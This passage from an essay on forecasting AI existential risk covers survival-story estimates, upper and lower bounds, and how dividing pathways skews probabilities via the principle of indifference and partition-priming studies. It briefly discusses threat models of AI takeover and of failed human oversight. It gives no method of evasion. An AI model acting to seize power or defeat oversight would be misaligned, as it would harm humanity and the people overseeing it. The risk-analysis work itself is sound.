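The moderate optimist's 6.25% is only slightly above the 5% threshold. A fifth layer that also fails half the time would cut it to 3.1%, and one with just a 20% chance of success would cut it to 5%. Cappelen and colleagues allow for "other survival stories" but see no obvious reason why these would vindicate the strong optimist. They are right, since 3.1% is still more than 300 times the strong optimist's figure. But the claim that moderate views imply at least 5% depends on having found nearly all the survival stories.

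The probabilities assigned to the existing layers can also be disputed. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* argues that the paper gives no good reason to rule out a 90% chance of success for alignment, though it doesn't claim that 90% is correct. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but that doesn't mean they will destroy humanity. Similarly, an AI might want some power without wanting unlimited power whatever the consequences. If the moderate optimist adopted the 90% figure and kept the other three layers at 50%, the probability of doom would fall to 1.25%.

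The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, objects more generally that the method will overestimate the probability of doom whenever it misses an important survival story. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of which have goals that conflict with ours. No human controls them, but none can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues treat this as an extreme case of oversight. Dung replies that it is at least a very unusual case, since people may not be detecting or disabling anything, and that their arguments against oversight don't obviously apply to it.

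Dung doesn't think a catch-all would fix the estimate, because a scenario can affect a forecaster's probability only if the forecaster has thought about it. Widening the definition of oversight to include worlds with many rival AI systems wouldn't fix it either if the forecaster still imagines only humans with shutdown switches.

Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, identifies an error in the opposite direction. In the coin model, humanity is safe once one story succeeds. This assumption is reasonable for what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls decisive risks, where a few agents with central control cause a sudden catastrophe. It is less reasonable for risks that accumulate. AI might gradually weaken many connected institutions, without any single powerful system causing the damage, until a shock makes them fail together. Vredenburgh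 compares this to a financial crisis, in which banks slowly become fragile without anyone noticing or correcting it.

A technical plateau wouldn't rule out such a collapse, because AI systems that couldn't individually threaten humanity might still be used everywhere. The moderate optimist gives a technical plateau a 50% chance. If a tenth of those worlds later collapsed through accumulated damage, the probability of doom would rise by 5 percentage points, from 6.25% to 11.25%.

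Accumulating risk might also make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues think an AI accident is one of the more promising routes to a ban. Vredenburgh objects that a weakening system can absorb small shocks until shortly before it fails, so there may be no useful warning. Each decision to deploy another AI system may also look safe by itself because it adds very little to the total risk.

### Upper and lower bounds

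Since the survival-story method can miss ways to survive, Dung treats its result as an upper bound on the probability of doom. The traditional method can miss ways to be destroyed, so he treats its result as a lower bound. He suggests using both methods, since the true probability should lie between the two results even if each list is incomplete. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

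The logic works if the component probabilities are correct, but in practice they are guesses. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk into four components of its own and reports that, as far as its authors know, nobody has asked experts to estimate them.

To see what guessing does to the upper bound, suppose there are really five layers of safety, each with a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed. The true probability of doom is then 3.1%. A forecaster who knows about only four of the layers might make any of these estimates:

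| Guessed chance that each layer fails | Supposed upper bound | Above the true 3.1%? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13.0% | yes |
| 50% | 6.25% | yes |
| 40% | 2.6% | no |

Guessing ten points too low on each layer more than cancels the effect of missing an entire layer. Vredenburgh's objection is a separate problem, because it means the upper bound could fail even if all four guesses were right.

Lower bounds have the same weakness. If six conditions for disaster each have a true probability of 60%, given the earlier ones, that route to disaster has a 4.7% chance. A forecaster who guesses 70% for each gets 11.8%. If the other routes are unlikely, this "lower bound" is well above the true probability of disaster.

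The bounds can be misleading when applied to existing estimates. If Carlsmith's original 5% is the lower bound and the moderate optimist's 6.25% is the upper bound, the risk must lie within a range of 1.25 percentage points. Nobody should believe that anyone knows it so precisely. If Carlsmith's revised 10% is used instead, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound. This contradiction is worse because Carlsmith's forecast ends in 2070, while the moderate optimist's estimate covers thousands of years. However, Carlsmith's definition of disaster may include some losses of power that Cappelen and colleagues would count as survival.

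A forecaster can make the bounds safer by choosing cautious guesses. For the upper bound, that means using the highest defensible chance that each survival story fails. The hesitant pessimist's highest figures, a 95% chance of failure at every layer, give an upper bound of 81%. For the lower bound, subtracting ten percentage points from each of Carlsmith's original six probabilities lowers his estimate from 5% to under 2%. A range from 2% to 81% is easier to defend than one from 5% to 6.25%, but it excludes very few of the opinions people hold.

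Dung hopes that adding more, and more concrete, scenarios will make the estimates increasingly precise. This would certainly narrow the range, since each new survival scenario lowers the upper bound and each new disaster scenario raises the lower one, but that happens whether or not the forecaster has judged the scenario's probability well. A contradiction between the two estimates is more informative, because it shows that something is wrong even when every component is a guess. The forecaster can then recheck the individual probabilities to look for the mistake. Finding no contradiction proves much less, especially if the same person made both estimates and already had a total in mind.

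## Why dividing the pathways differently changes the answer

Every estimate so far has started from somebody's list of parts, such as DeepMind's four pathways or Carlsmith's six conditions. When the parts are multiplied, dividing them differently needn't change the answer. Someone who divides one of Carlsmith's conditions into two should choose two probabilities that multiply to the old one, so the final probability stays the same. When pathways are counted, dividing one can change the answer, because each new entry automatically gets as much probability as each of the others.

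One forecaster might keep DeepMind's four pathways. Another could reasonably split scaling into separate pathways for more training compute, more compute for running models (called inference), and more data. A third might leave scaling as one pathway and divide recursive improvement by whether the AI improves algorithms, chips or training data. A fourth might merge scaling with collectives, since the two overlap.

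| Change to the list | Gradual pathways | Sudden pathways | Counting rule gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Split scaling into three | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Split recursive improvement into three | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| Merge scaling with collectives | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Split both scaling and recursive improvement into three | 4 | 4 | 50% |

All four forecasters agree about which kinds of progress are gradual, and nothing about AI differs from one row to the next.

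In the original list, scaling has a probability of 25%. After the split, its three parts have 1/6 each, or 50% together, while each of the other pathways drops from 25% to 17%. The forecaster has doubled the probability of scaling without any new evidence. Under the law of total probability, the three parts should share the original 25%, and the chance of a gradual arrival would still be 50%. Partition dependence is therefore a problem for forecasters who get their weights from the list. A forecaster with an independent reason to give scaling 25% can divide it into any number of parts without changing that total.

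Less extreme conditional probabilities make the estimate slightly less sensitive to how the pathways are divided. The earlier figures, which ranged from 0.9 for scaling to 0.3 for recursive improvement, gave 60% with equal weights. Splitting the scaling pathway raises that to 70%, and splitting the recursive improvement pathway lowers it to 50%.

### How to get any fraction

The counting rule can produce any fraction strictly between 0 and 1, as long as at least one pathway on the list fits the prediction and at least one doesn't.

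Suppose *g* pathways fit and *s* don't, and somebody wants the answer to be *p*/*q*, where *p* and *q* are whole numbers and *p* is smaller than *q*. Choose a whole number *k* large enough that *kp* is at least *g* and *k*(*q* − *p*) is at least *s*. Splitting one pathway into *j* parts adds *j* − 1 entries to the list. So split one fitting pathway into *kp* − *g* + 1 parts, which brings the number that fit to *kp*. Then split one of the others into *k*(*q* − *p*) − *s* + 1 parts, which brings the number that don't fit to *k*(*q* − *p*). The list now has *kq* entries, and the fraction that fit is

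*kp* / *kq* = *p*/*q*.

For example, with *k* = 2, splitting scaling into 17 parts gives 90% from the DeepMind list, because those parts and collectives make 18 gradual pathways out of 20. Splitting recursive improvement into 197 parts instead gives 1%, because 2 of the 200 pathways are then gradual.

The proof assumes that a pathway can be split into as many parts as needed and that every part is as gradual or sudden as the whole. Both assumptions are easy to satisfy. For example, one can divide scaling by the country that leads it, or by the day of the week when somebody first switches the superintelligence on. The proof shows that the counting rule excludes no fraction except 0 and 1, so any reason to prefer 50% to 90% has to come from something other than the rule. It doesn't show that all fractions are equally reasonable, and nobody would take dividing by weekday seriously.

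### A book, a chord and a cube

This problem is much older than forecasts about AI. John Maynard Keynes, the economist who named the principle of indifference, begins his discussion of it in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) with a list of contradictions it produces. One concerns a book whose colour we know nothing about. We have no more reason to think the book is red than that it isn't, so the principle gives red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for black and 1/2 for blue. The book can't be more than one of these colours, so the three probabilities should add up to at most 1, but they add up to 3/2.

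Another of Keynes's examples is closer to counting pathways. Suppose we know nothing about the sizes of countries, and so judge a man as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. Together, these judgments make him twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But if we had started with only the British Isles and France, we would have called those two equally likely. Keynes thinks it implausible that the number of names we know for the parts of a place is evidence about how many people live there. Likewise, the number of names we know for kinds of scaling is no better evidence about how superintelligence will arrive.

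Both examples involve lists. A continuous quantity has no separate cases to count, so people apply the principle to equal lengths, angles or areas instead. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that the choice among these can change the answer. He considered a circle with an equilateral triangle inside it, touching the circle at all three corners, and asked how likely a random chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

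- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle. The chord can leave that point in any direction within a range of 180 degrees, and it is longer than a side if it passes through the triangle's 60-degree corner. The probability is 60/180, or **1/3**.
- Pick a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it. The chord is longer than a side if it crosses the radius less than halfway out from the centre. The probability is **1/2**.
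- Pick the chord's midpoint from anywhere inside the circle. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is **1/4**.

The first method treats equal angles as equally likely, the second equal distances, and the third equal areas. Bertrand concluded that none of the answers was right or wrong, because the question was badly posed.

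The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory example needs less geometry. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. How likely is the next cube to have a side of no more than half a foot? Half the range of lengths qualifies, which suggests 1/2. But a cube with a half-foot side has faces of a quarter of a square foot, out of a possible range of up to one square foot, which suggests 1/4. Using volume gives 1/8, a result Schwarz also derives for a version in centimetres in *Simplicity and indifference*. Van Fraassen regards it as clearly settled that neither the principle of indifference nor any other logical ground determines unique probabilities.

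A forecast about superintelligence can run into both kinds of trouble. The pathways form a list, like the countries, but the speed of arrival is continuous, like the size of a cube. Suppose all we know is that the gap between the first AGI and the first superintelligence will be between one and ten years. The chance that it will be at least five years depends on the scale:

| Treated as evenly spread | Chance of a gap of at least five years |
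|---|---|
| Length of the gap in years | 56% |
| Length of the gap in powers of ten | 30% |
| Speed (the share of the gap closed per year) | 11% |

Yudkowsky's antiprediction used the second scale, though over a far wider range.

Even with a finite list of possibilities, the probabilities can depend on how we group them. In *Problems for Probability*, the philosopher John Norton describes a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares, in rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1. Someone has picked a square, and we don't know how. If the five rows are equally likely, the single squares at the top and bottom each have a probability of 1/5. Both are in the middle column, so that column has a probability of at least 2/5. But the board looks the same from the side, so we have as much reason to treat the five columns as equally likely, which gives the middle column only 1/5. We can avoid this conflict by giving each of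 the 13 squares a probability of 1/13, but pathways have no smallest units that we could count in the same way.

Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, identifies two strategies for resolving the paradox. One is to say that the problem combines several questions, each with its own answer. The other is to show that it is a single question with a single answer. The first is appealing for chords, because three people could draw them in three ways and all be right. It helps much less with pathways, because the forecasters who give 33%, 50% and 67% are all answering the same question.

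A forecaster who wants to keep counting therefore needs a rule for choosing the division.

### Keynes and indivisible alternatives

Keynes noticed that the contradictions arise when people treat alternatives as equally likely even though they contain different or indefinite numbers of smaller ones. He therefore ruled out applying the principle to a pair of alternatives if we know that either can be split into two possible, incompatible alternatives of the same form as the original pair. "The card is the four of clubs" passes this test, because no playing card consists of two playing cards. "He lives in the British Isles" fails if Ireland and Great Britain count as countries too. Keynes also required the relevant evidence to be symmetrical, meaning that anything we know about one alternative has a counterpart for the other.

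DeepMind's pathways fail both requirements. "Scaling will contribute most" can be split into three statements of the same form, about training, inference and data. Training can be split again into more chips and better chips, and there is no sign that this process ends in a set of smallest pathways. The evidence is also uneven, because only scaling has a record that forecasters can fit a model to. Under Keynes's rule, forecasters therefore shouldn't count these pathways, however they are divided.

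The rule's main weakness is its reliance on the phrase "of the same form". Keynes concedes that alternatives with nothing substantial in common can always be split, because any statement *a* divides into "*a* and *b*" and "*a* and not *b*". For example, scaling divides into scaling with the leading laboratory in America and scaling with it elsewhere. Blocking that split requires defining the form of a proper pathway, which is most of what the rule was supposed to settle.

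Continuous quantities are also a problem, because any interval contains smaller ones. For a point on a line, Keynes suggests fixing a length and treating all intervals of that length as the alternatives. Ramsey (1922), reviewing Keynes's book, thought he had not repaired the principle. One worry is that equal intervals on one scale can be unequal on another. Norton illustrates this with the colours of the unseen book. The ranges 400 to 500 nanometres and 600 to 700 nanometres are equally wide in wavelength, but the first is more than twice as wide in frequency.

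Still, I think Keynes's rule is right here, even if nobody can state it perfectly. It allows counting for cards and dice, where counting works, and forbids it where a new heading would change the answer.

### Jaynes and symmetry

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought critics had been unfair to the principle of indifference. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he points out that James Clerk Maxwell used it in the nineteenth century to predict the viscosity of gases without any data on how individual molecules move, and that experiments confirmed the prediction. Anyone who rejects the principle outright has to explain such successes.

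Jaynes proposed being indifferent between problems instead of events. If two problems leave us in the same state of knowledge, we should assign the same probabilities in both. Bertrand's question doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so its answer, if it has one, must stay the same when we make the circle slightly smaller or move it slightly to one side.

These requirements turn out to be strict. Let *r* be the distance from the centre of the circle to the midpoint of the chord, and *R* the radius. Jaynes shows that if the size of the circle is irrelevant, the probability density of the midpoint per unit of area must be

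*f*(*r*) = *q* *r*^(*q* − 2) / (2π*R*^*q*)

for some positive constant *q*. Adding up the probability within half the radius gives (1/2)^*q* for a long chord. The answer of 1/3 drops out at this stage, because the method behind it produces a density of a different shape. The other two survive, with *q* = 1 giving 1/2 and *q* = 2 giving 1/4. Requiring the same distribution after the circle moves then forces *q* to be 1, so the answer is 1/2.

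He and a colleague also tested this by standing and tossing broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor. The chords from 128 successful tosses closely matched the predicted distribution.

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, replies convincingly that what a symmetry requires depends on how one imagines choosing the chord. He derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same three symmetries (rotation, size and position). A straw thrown from a distance can cross two overlapping circles, so Jaynes compares the chords it makes in each. If one instead chooses midpoints by throwing darts, the same symmetries lead to 1/4.

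Drory also ran an experiment, in which he stood a thin pointed stick on the edge of a circle and let it fall 700 times. It fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords (34%) were longer than the triangle's side. That agrees with the 1/3 he had derived from symmetry. In his view, Jaynes had analysed the throwing of straws, so it isn't surprising that throwing straws confirmed the analysis. Jaynes's method can't be used to choose a procedure, but it is useful once somebody has specified one.

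There is no random physical procedure for selecting a pathway to superintelligence that we could analyse. For a finite list, the natural symmetry is that swapping entries leaves the problem unchanged. In Jaynes's example of a shuffled pack, the cards' original order shouldn't matter. But swapping scaling with recursive improvement does change the problem, because we know different things about them. Ignoring all that knowledge and keeping only the labels "pathway 1" to "pathway 4" would make the problem symmetrical. A list of six labels would be just as symmetrical, so symmetry doesn't determine how many pathways to list.

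Jaynes's own standard seems to count against the counting rule. He holds that whatever a problem leaves unspecified must not affect its answer. The question "Will superintelligence arrive gradually?" doesn't specify how to divide the pathways, so its answer shouldn't depend on the division. But the proof above shows that the counting rule's answer can always change with the division. Jaynes discusses a similar problem about a mixture of wine and water in unknown proportions, and suspects that it leaves so much unspecified that no solution could satisfy every requirement at once.

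### Huemer and explanation

In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, Huemer (2009) starts from a simple defence of indifference. Suppose a probability measures how much reason we have to believe something. If we had more reason to believe A than B, we would have a reason to prefer A. So if we have no reason to prefer either, we must have equal reason to believe both, and their probabilities are equal. He admits that this assumes reasons come in measurable amounts.

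To choose between partitions, he adds that we should spread probability evenly over whatever is most basic in the order of explanation. Causes are more basic than their effects, earlier states than later ones, and parts than wholes. In one example, someone draws a marble that is red, blue or green, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Counting the lamp's two states gives a 1/2 chance that it is on, but counting the marble's three possible colors gives 1/3, which is clearly better because the color determines whether the lamp is on.

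In another example, scientists put an artificial brain into one of 4 million possible states, 100,000 of which are painful. Dividing its experience into pain, pleasure and neither gives a 1/3 chance of pain, while counting brain states gives 2.5%. The rule can settle some continuous cases too. If a driver takes between one and two hours to cover 100 miles, Huemer spreads probability evenly over her possible speeds, because her speed explains how long the trip takes.

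This rule is the most promising for anyone who wants to count pathways, because it gives a reason to count them instead of dividing the future into "gradual" and "sudden" and stopping at 50%. The pathway helps to explain the speed, as the marble explains the lamp. The rule also determines which row to use in the table of gaps between AGI and superintelligence. The speed of progress explains the length of the gap, so the chance of a gap of at least five years would be 11%.

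But DeepMind's headings can themselves be explained by more basic factors. Parts are more basic than wholes, which suggests replacing scaling with training, inference and data, and dividing everything else in the same way. Those parts depend in turn on the supply of chips, investors' decisions and how quickly good ideas run out. The speed of progress also has causes, so the 11% has to be given up too. Huemer suggests using the most basic level one knows about and revising if a deeper one is found. For superintelligence, that would mean giving up pathways and estimating their causes, few of which can be listed and counted.

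Even people who agree on the level of explanation can divide it in different ways. Smithson's *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism* uses three theories about the laws of nature: that they are deterministic, that they are probabilistic, and that they merely summarize what happens, a view associated with David Hume. Huemer would give each theory a probability of 1/3. Someone who groups the first two as "laws that govern" would give Hume's view 1/2. Both lists are at the same level of explanation, so Huemer's rule can't choose between them. The same problem arises when someone merges the scaling and collectives pathways.

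Smithson tries to repair the rule on Huemer's behalf by dividing a level into its most specific possibilities, or into groups that each contain equally many of them. Dividing a deck into four suits of thirteen cards would meet this requirement, but dividing it into "the three of clubs" and "any other card" would not. Applying the repaired rule to pathways would require knowing how many specific pathways fall under each heading, and even that might not help. When Smithson applies the rule to theories of natural laws, probabilistic laws get all the probability because there are so many more possible versions of them. He thinks this is plainly the wrong way to settle the dispute. He adds a further condition to prevent it, but can't find a division that satisfies both requirements.

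### When the rules disagree about history

The choice of rule can even decide whether past cases count as evidence. In an earlier example, eight of ten technologies had arrived gradually, and Laplace's rule of succession gave a 75% chance that the next would too. Huemer uses his own rule to defend Laplace's. He argues that the underlying chance of a gradual arrival helps explain the individual results, so we should treat every value of that chance as equally likely.

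Keynes divides such cases differently. He discusses an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions, and objects to treating the proportions as equally likely because they can arise in different numbers of ways. With four balls, exactly two can be black in six ways, but exactly one can be black in only four. He prefers to treat every complete arrangement as equally likely. For the ten technologies, every sequence of gradual and sudden arrivals then has the same probability in advance, so the chance that the eleventh is gradual is 50%, however the first ten arrived.

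That looks like a good reason to side with Huemer, since a rule that prevents anyone from learning from experience has little to recommend it. Smithson argues that Huemer isn't safe either. Take two theories about technology:

1. Each new technology has the same fixed chance of arriving gradually.
2. The chance was fixed until now, but from now on it is zero.

The two theories predict the same past, so historical evidence can't favour one over the other. If they start with equal weights, the probability that the next arrival is gradual approaches 1/2 as a long run of gradual arrivals rules out the alternatives.

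The second theory is artificial for most technologies, and it would be silly to give it half the weight when predicting the next kind of bridge. But Yudkowsky holds a view like it about superintelligence. A long list of gradual technologies is weak evidence against his view, because it isn't about those technologies.

### Weighting by length of description

A forecaster could give simpler possibilities more probability instead of choosing one division and weighting its pathways equally. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed a rule of this kind in the 1960s. One writes each hypothesis as a computer program and gives a program of *L* bits a weight of 2^(−*L*), so each extra bit halves the weight.

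Weighting pathways by description length handles splitting well. Suppose scaling takes *L* bits to describe, and one more bit is enough to specify either half of it. Each half then gets a weight of 2^(−(*L* + 1)), so together they have the same weight that scaling had before. Dividing scaling by day of the week doesn't increase its total weight either, because specifying the day takes extra bits, which lowers the weight of each part. This method also fits the common view that simple theories should start with a higher probability.

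The trouble is that length depends on the language. A crude version with English words makes this easy to see. Let each pathway's weight halve with every word in its name:

| Names for the four pathways | Chance of a gradual arrival |
|---|---|
| Scaling; collectives; paradigm shifts; recursive improvement | 67% |
| Scaling; collectives; breakthroughs; takeoff | 50% |
| More computing power; many cooperating systems; breakthroughs; takeoff | 20% |

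Programs are much better defined than English names, and switching between two general-purpose programming languages provably changes a weight by no more than a fixed factor. Enough data would outweigh that factor, but it can be very large. If translating between the languages takes 20 bits, the factor is about a million, and nobody has data on earlier superintelligences to outweigh it. Nobody has written "multi-agent collectives" as a program either. This rule doesn't require choosing one division of the pathways, but it does require choosing a language, and that choice can matter just as much.

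### Does ignorance have a probability?

None of the four rules gives a forecaster one correct division of the pathways. One response is that the rules were attempting something impossible.

Norton separates the principle of indifference into two claims. The first is that we shouldn't prefer one possibility to another without a reason, and he considers this harmless. The second is that we should express this lack of preference with equal probabilities, and he blames this claim for the paradoxes.

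His argument starts from complete ignorance. Two coins are on display, and we know nothing about how they got there. They may never have been tossed. A collector might have arranged them to show one head and one tail, for instance. If our evidence is completely neutral, it gives "heads then tails" and "tails then heads" the same support, *I*. It also gives support *I* to "exactly one head", because we have no more reason to expect that than anything else. But "exactly one head" means that one of the first two is true, so if support were a probability, its value would be *I* + *I*. That equals *I* only if *I* is zero. All four possible results would then have probability zero, when their probabilities should add up to 1. So no single probability function can express complete ignorance.

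Support of Norton's kind doesn't change when someone splits a pathway. Scaling has support *I*, each of its three parts has support *I*, and so does "superintelligence will arrive gradually". But this kind of support can't guide how to divide a budget. Some philosophers use a set of probabilities instead. There is also so much evidence on scaling alone that probably no one is completely ignorant about pathways. Norton's argument is best read as a warning that a 50% estimate reached by counting pathways can look the same as one based on knowledge.

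The philosopher Roger White defends the principle of indifference in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010), arguing that the contradictions appear before anyone mentions probability. His example is a square of unknown size, but the argument also applies to pathways. Suppose the evidence favours neither scaling nor recursive improvement, and also favours neither training compute nor recursive improvement. It seems to follow that the evidence favours neither scaling nor training compute. Yet training compute is only one of the ways scaling could happen, so the evidence must surely favour scaling. At least one of the first two judgements was therefore wrong. The principle applies only when such judgements are right, so White thinks it isn't the source of the contradictions.

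White and Norton disagree about whether evidence can be neutral between a whole and one of its parts. White finds this absurd, whereas Norton thinks it is what complete ignorance amounts to. For pathways, White seems to me to have the stronger argument. Someone who understands that training compute is a kind of scaling can't sensibly be neutral between betting on scaling and betting on training compute, because the bet on scaling wins whenever the other bet does and sometimes when the other bet loses.

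But White's defence doesn't justify the counting rule. If he is right, a forecaster may give two pathways equal probability only when the evidence is balanced between them, and someone has to check this for each pair. Separate headings in a paper don't show whether the evidence is balanced.

Emily Adlam's *Against Self-Location* (2024) denies that indifference is a principle of rationality that holds in advance of experience. It considers a person who knows all the facts about the world except which of several identical people they are. No physical process determines the answer, and Adlam argues that rationality doesn't require any particular assignment of probabilities. She contrasts this with ordinary uncertainty, such as waking without an alarm and wondering what time it is. Biological processes determine when someone wakes, and a sensible guess should reflect them as far as possible.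 Uncertainty about pathways is of the ordinary kind, because research results, money and chip supplies will determine which pathway leads to superintelligence. Evidence about those factors is a better guide to the probabilities than any way of dividing the list.

### Signs of a suspect division

Someone who reads a count of pathways can still look for signs that the division has distorted it.

One problem with counting pathways is that the entries can be at different levels of detail. A list that includes both "inference compute" and "paradigm shifts" gives the same probability to one item in a company's budget as to all possible new ideas. It helps to divide every entry by the same criterion. For example, a forecaster who divides scaling by the resource that grows can also divide recursive improvement by the resource that AI improves.

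A second sign is that all the splits are on one side. If three of the four gradual pathways are kinds of scaling while recursive improvement is a single entry, splitting recursive improvement into three as well lowers the answer from 67% to 50%. A good part of the 67% therefore came from how the pathways were divided. Balanced splits don't prove that a list is good, however. Splitting one pathway on each side into three restores the original 50% only because it adds the same number of entries to both sides, and it would do so whatever the facts about AI were.

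Choosing the categories after deciding on the conclusion is the hardest problem to detect, because the finished list may still look sensible. It helps to find out when and why the list was written. DeepMind's list does well here because it wasn't written to calculate the chance of a gradual arrival. The sorting into gradual and sudden is more open to suspicion, since whoever does it can see what the total will be. A team can reduce the risk by having one person finalize the list before anyone states the prediction, and another person sort it. The list could still affect the answer, because the way it is divided can also influence the people who assign the probabilities.

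A forecaster can have honest reasons to split a pathway late. Inference compute might deserve its own entry because new results show that it matters more than people had thought. But those results are evidence about how likely the scaling pathway is, so the forecaster can raise its weight from, say, 25% to 35% and explain why. Other people can then argue about whether 35% is too high. If the forecaster instead splits scaling into three entries and counts them, its probability rises to 50% without anyone having to give a reason for that number.

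## How the list shown to people changes their estimates

If a forecaster judges each pathway's probability instead of counting headings, the estimates need not depend on how the list is divided, but the list can still influence those judgements. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s by asking similar groups of people about the same events and changing only how the possibilities are divided. The estimates usually shift with the division, but the size of the shift varies widely between experiments.

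### A car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The diagram had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Some saw the full diagram, and others saw it with three branches removed.

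Anyone who noticed the gap should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". In one comparison, people who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures there and another 39% under the three branches that were left out of the second group's tree. The second group should therefore have put about 47% in "all other problems", but put only 14% there. They assigned the other 33 percentage points to the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure for "all other problems" rose by only about half as much as it should have.

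This is the best evidence that people will tend to assign too little probability to a catch-all for undescribed pathways. Telling them that the list is incomplete may not help much either, since the participants had already seen a branch marked "all other problems".

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch to be more important when it was presented as two separate branches. Adding detail beneath the existing branches had only small effects. If the same is true of AI pathways, splitting scaling into three headings will influence readers more than writing three paragraphs about it under one heading.

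Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three explanations for the missing 33 points. People may fail to think of causes that aren't shown (availability), be unsure where a cause belongs and file it under a visible branch (ambiguity), or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). The results suggest that availability is a broad threat to such estimates and that ambiguity sometimes adds to it. This is a problem for forecasters, because clearer headings can reduce ambiguity but can't reveal pathways that nobody has thought of.

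In an experiment reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased by a pruned tree, but they still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches.

### Why the parts seem likelier than the whole

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general account of why splitting a branch raises its estimate. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description brings some evidence to mind, and the strength of that evidence is its *support*, written *s*. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

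*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

Describing a possibility by its parts can bring more evidence to mind, so the parts together have at least as much support as the whole did. Suppose scaling has a support of 3 and everything else has 6. Scaling's judged probability is then 3/9, or 33%. Listing training compute, inference compute and data separately might raise scaling's support to 4, and its probability to 4/10, or 40%. Listing the parts of "everything else" instead would lower scaling's probability, for example to 3/11, or 27%, if the support for everything else rose to 8.

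When Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about causes of death, the students put the probability that a death was due to natural causes at 58%. Separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. People know that heart disease is a natural cause, but naming it makes deaths from it easier to think of.

The theory also predicts that when there are only two alternatives, their probabilities will add up to exactly 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100%, and proposed an extension of the theory to allow for them. Unpacking usually raises an estimate, but support theory isn't reliable enough to use as a formula for correcting one.

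### The pull towards equal shares

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also occurs when nothing is hidden. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week. That wording suggests two cases (Sunday is hottest or it isn't), and splitting the probability equally gives 1/2. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven cases and a probability of 1/7. Both questions are about the same event, and everyone knows the days of the week.

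The first study had 94 participants and used three questions of this kind. When the wording suggested many cases, 49% of participants answered with the corresponding equal share, compared with 19% when it suggested two. In another study, 73 people had some real evidence to consider, part of a recommendation letter for one of 100 applicants to a company that would hire 10. The median estimate of that applicant's chance of being hired was 40% with the two-case wording and 23% with the many-case wording.

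People also seem to apply something like the counting rule without being asked to. Fox and Levav argue in *Partition–Edit–Count* that when people learn something new, they typically divide the possibilities into interchangeable cases, cross out the ones they can now exclude, and count what is left. In the familiar Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, then opens another door that is empty. Most people see two closed doors and give each a 1/2 chance of hiding the prize, although the one the contestant didn't pick has a 2/3 chance. Somebody who hears that scaling has stalled might similarly cross it off the DeepMind list and give the other three pathways a 1/3 chance each.

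Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, studied the formal interviews that analysts use to get probabilities from experts. They suggest that a typical expert starts with equal probabilities for every event on the list and then adjusts them too little. This bias toward equal probabilities was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading specialists in decision analysis were still susceptible. Fox and Clemen argue that availability, ambiguity and credibility can't fully account for it.

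A simple formula captures the idea. If the list has *n* entries and the forecaster's evidence alone would support a probability *e*, then

judged probability = (1 − *w*) × *e* + *w* × 1/*n*.

Here *w* is the weight on equal shares. If *w* is 1, the forecaster uses the counting rule, and if *w* is 0, the list has no effect. If an outcome covers several entries, the last term becomes *w* times the share of entries it covers.

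Learning should lower *w*. *Between Ignorance and Truth* (See, Fox and Rottenstreich, 2006) reports experiments in which people saw sequences of objects, such as coloured shapes, with some features more common than others, and then estimated how likely each feature was. Their answers were a compromise between the frequencies they had seen and equal shares for the possible values. People who were more confident in what they had learned were less biased, but confidence made no difference when the experiment made the number of values especially obvious. An explicit list of pathways also makes the number of entries very obvious, so confidence may not reduce the bias there either.

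### Does the effect replicate?

*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 American adults. Each person saw only the two-case wording or only the wording that suggests more cases. The last column below shows *w*, estimated by applying the formula to the average answers.

| Event | Average with two-case wording | Average with many-case wording | Implied weight on equal shares |
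|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 31.9% | 26.7% | 15% |
| Michigan wins a league of seven lacrosse teams | 27.7% | 25.1% | 8% |
| IBM's share price rises most among 30 companies | 19.8% | 18.0% | 4% |
| The hottest day falls on a weekday | 56.8% | 66.9% | 47% |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs for 100 people | 59.9% | 47.5% | 31% |

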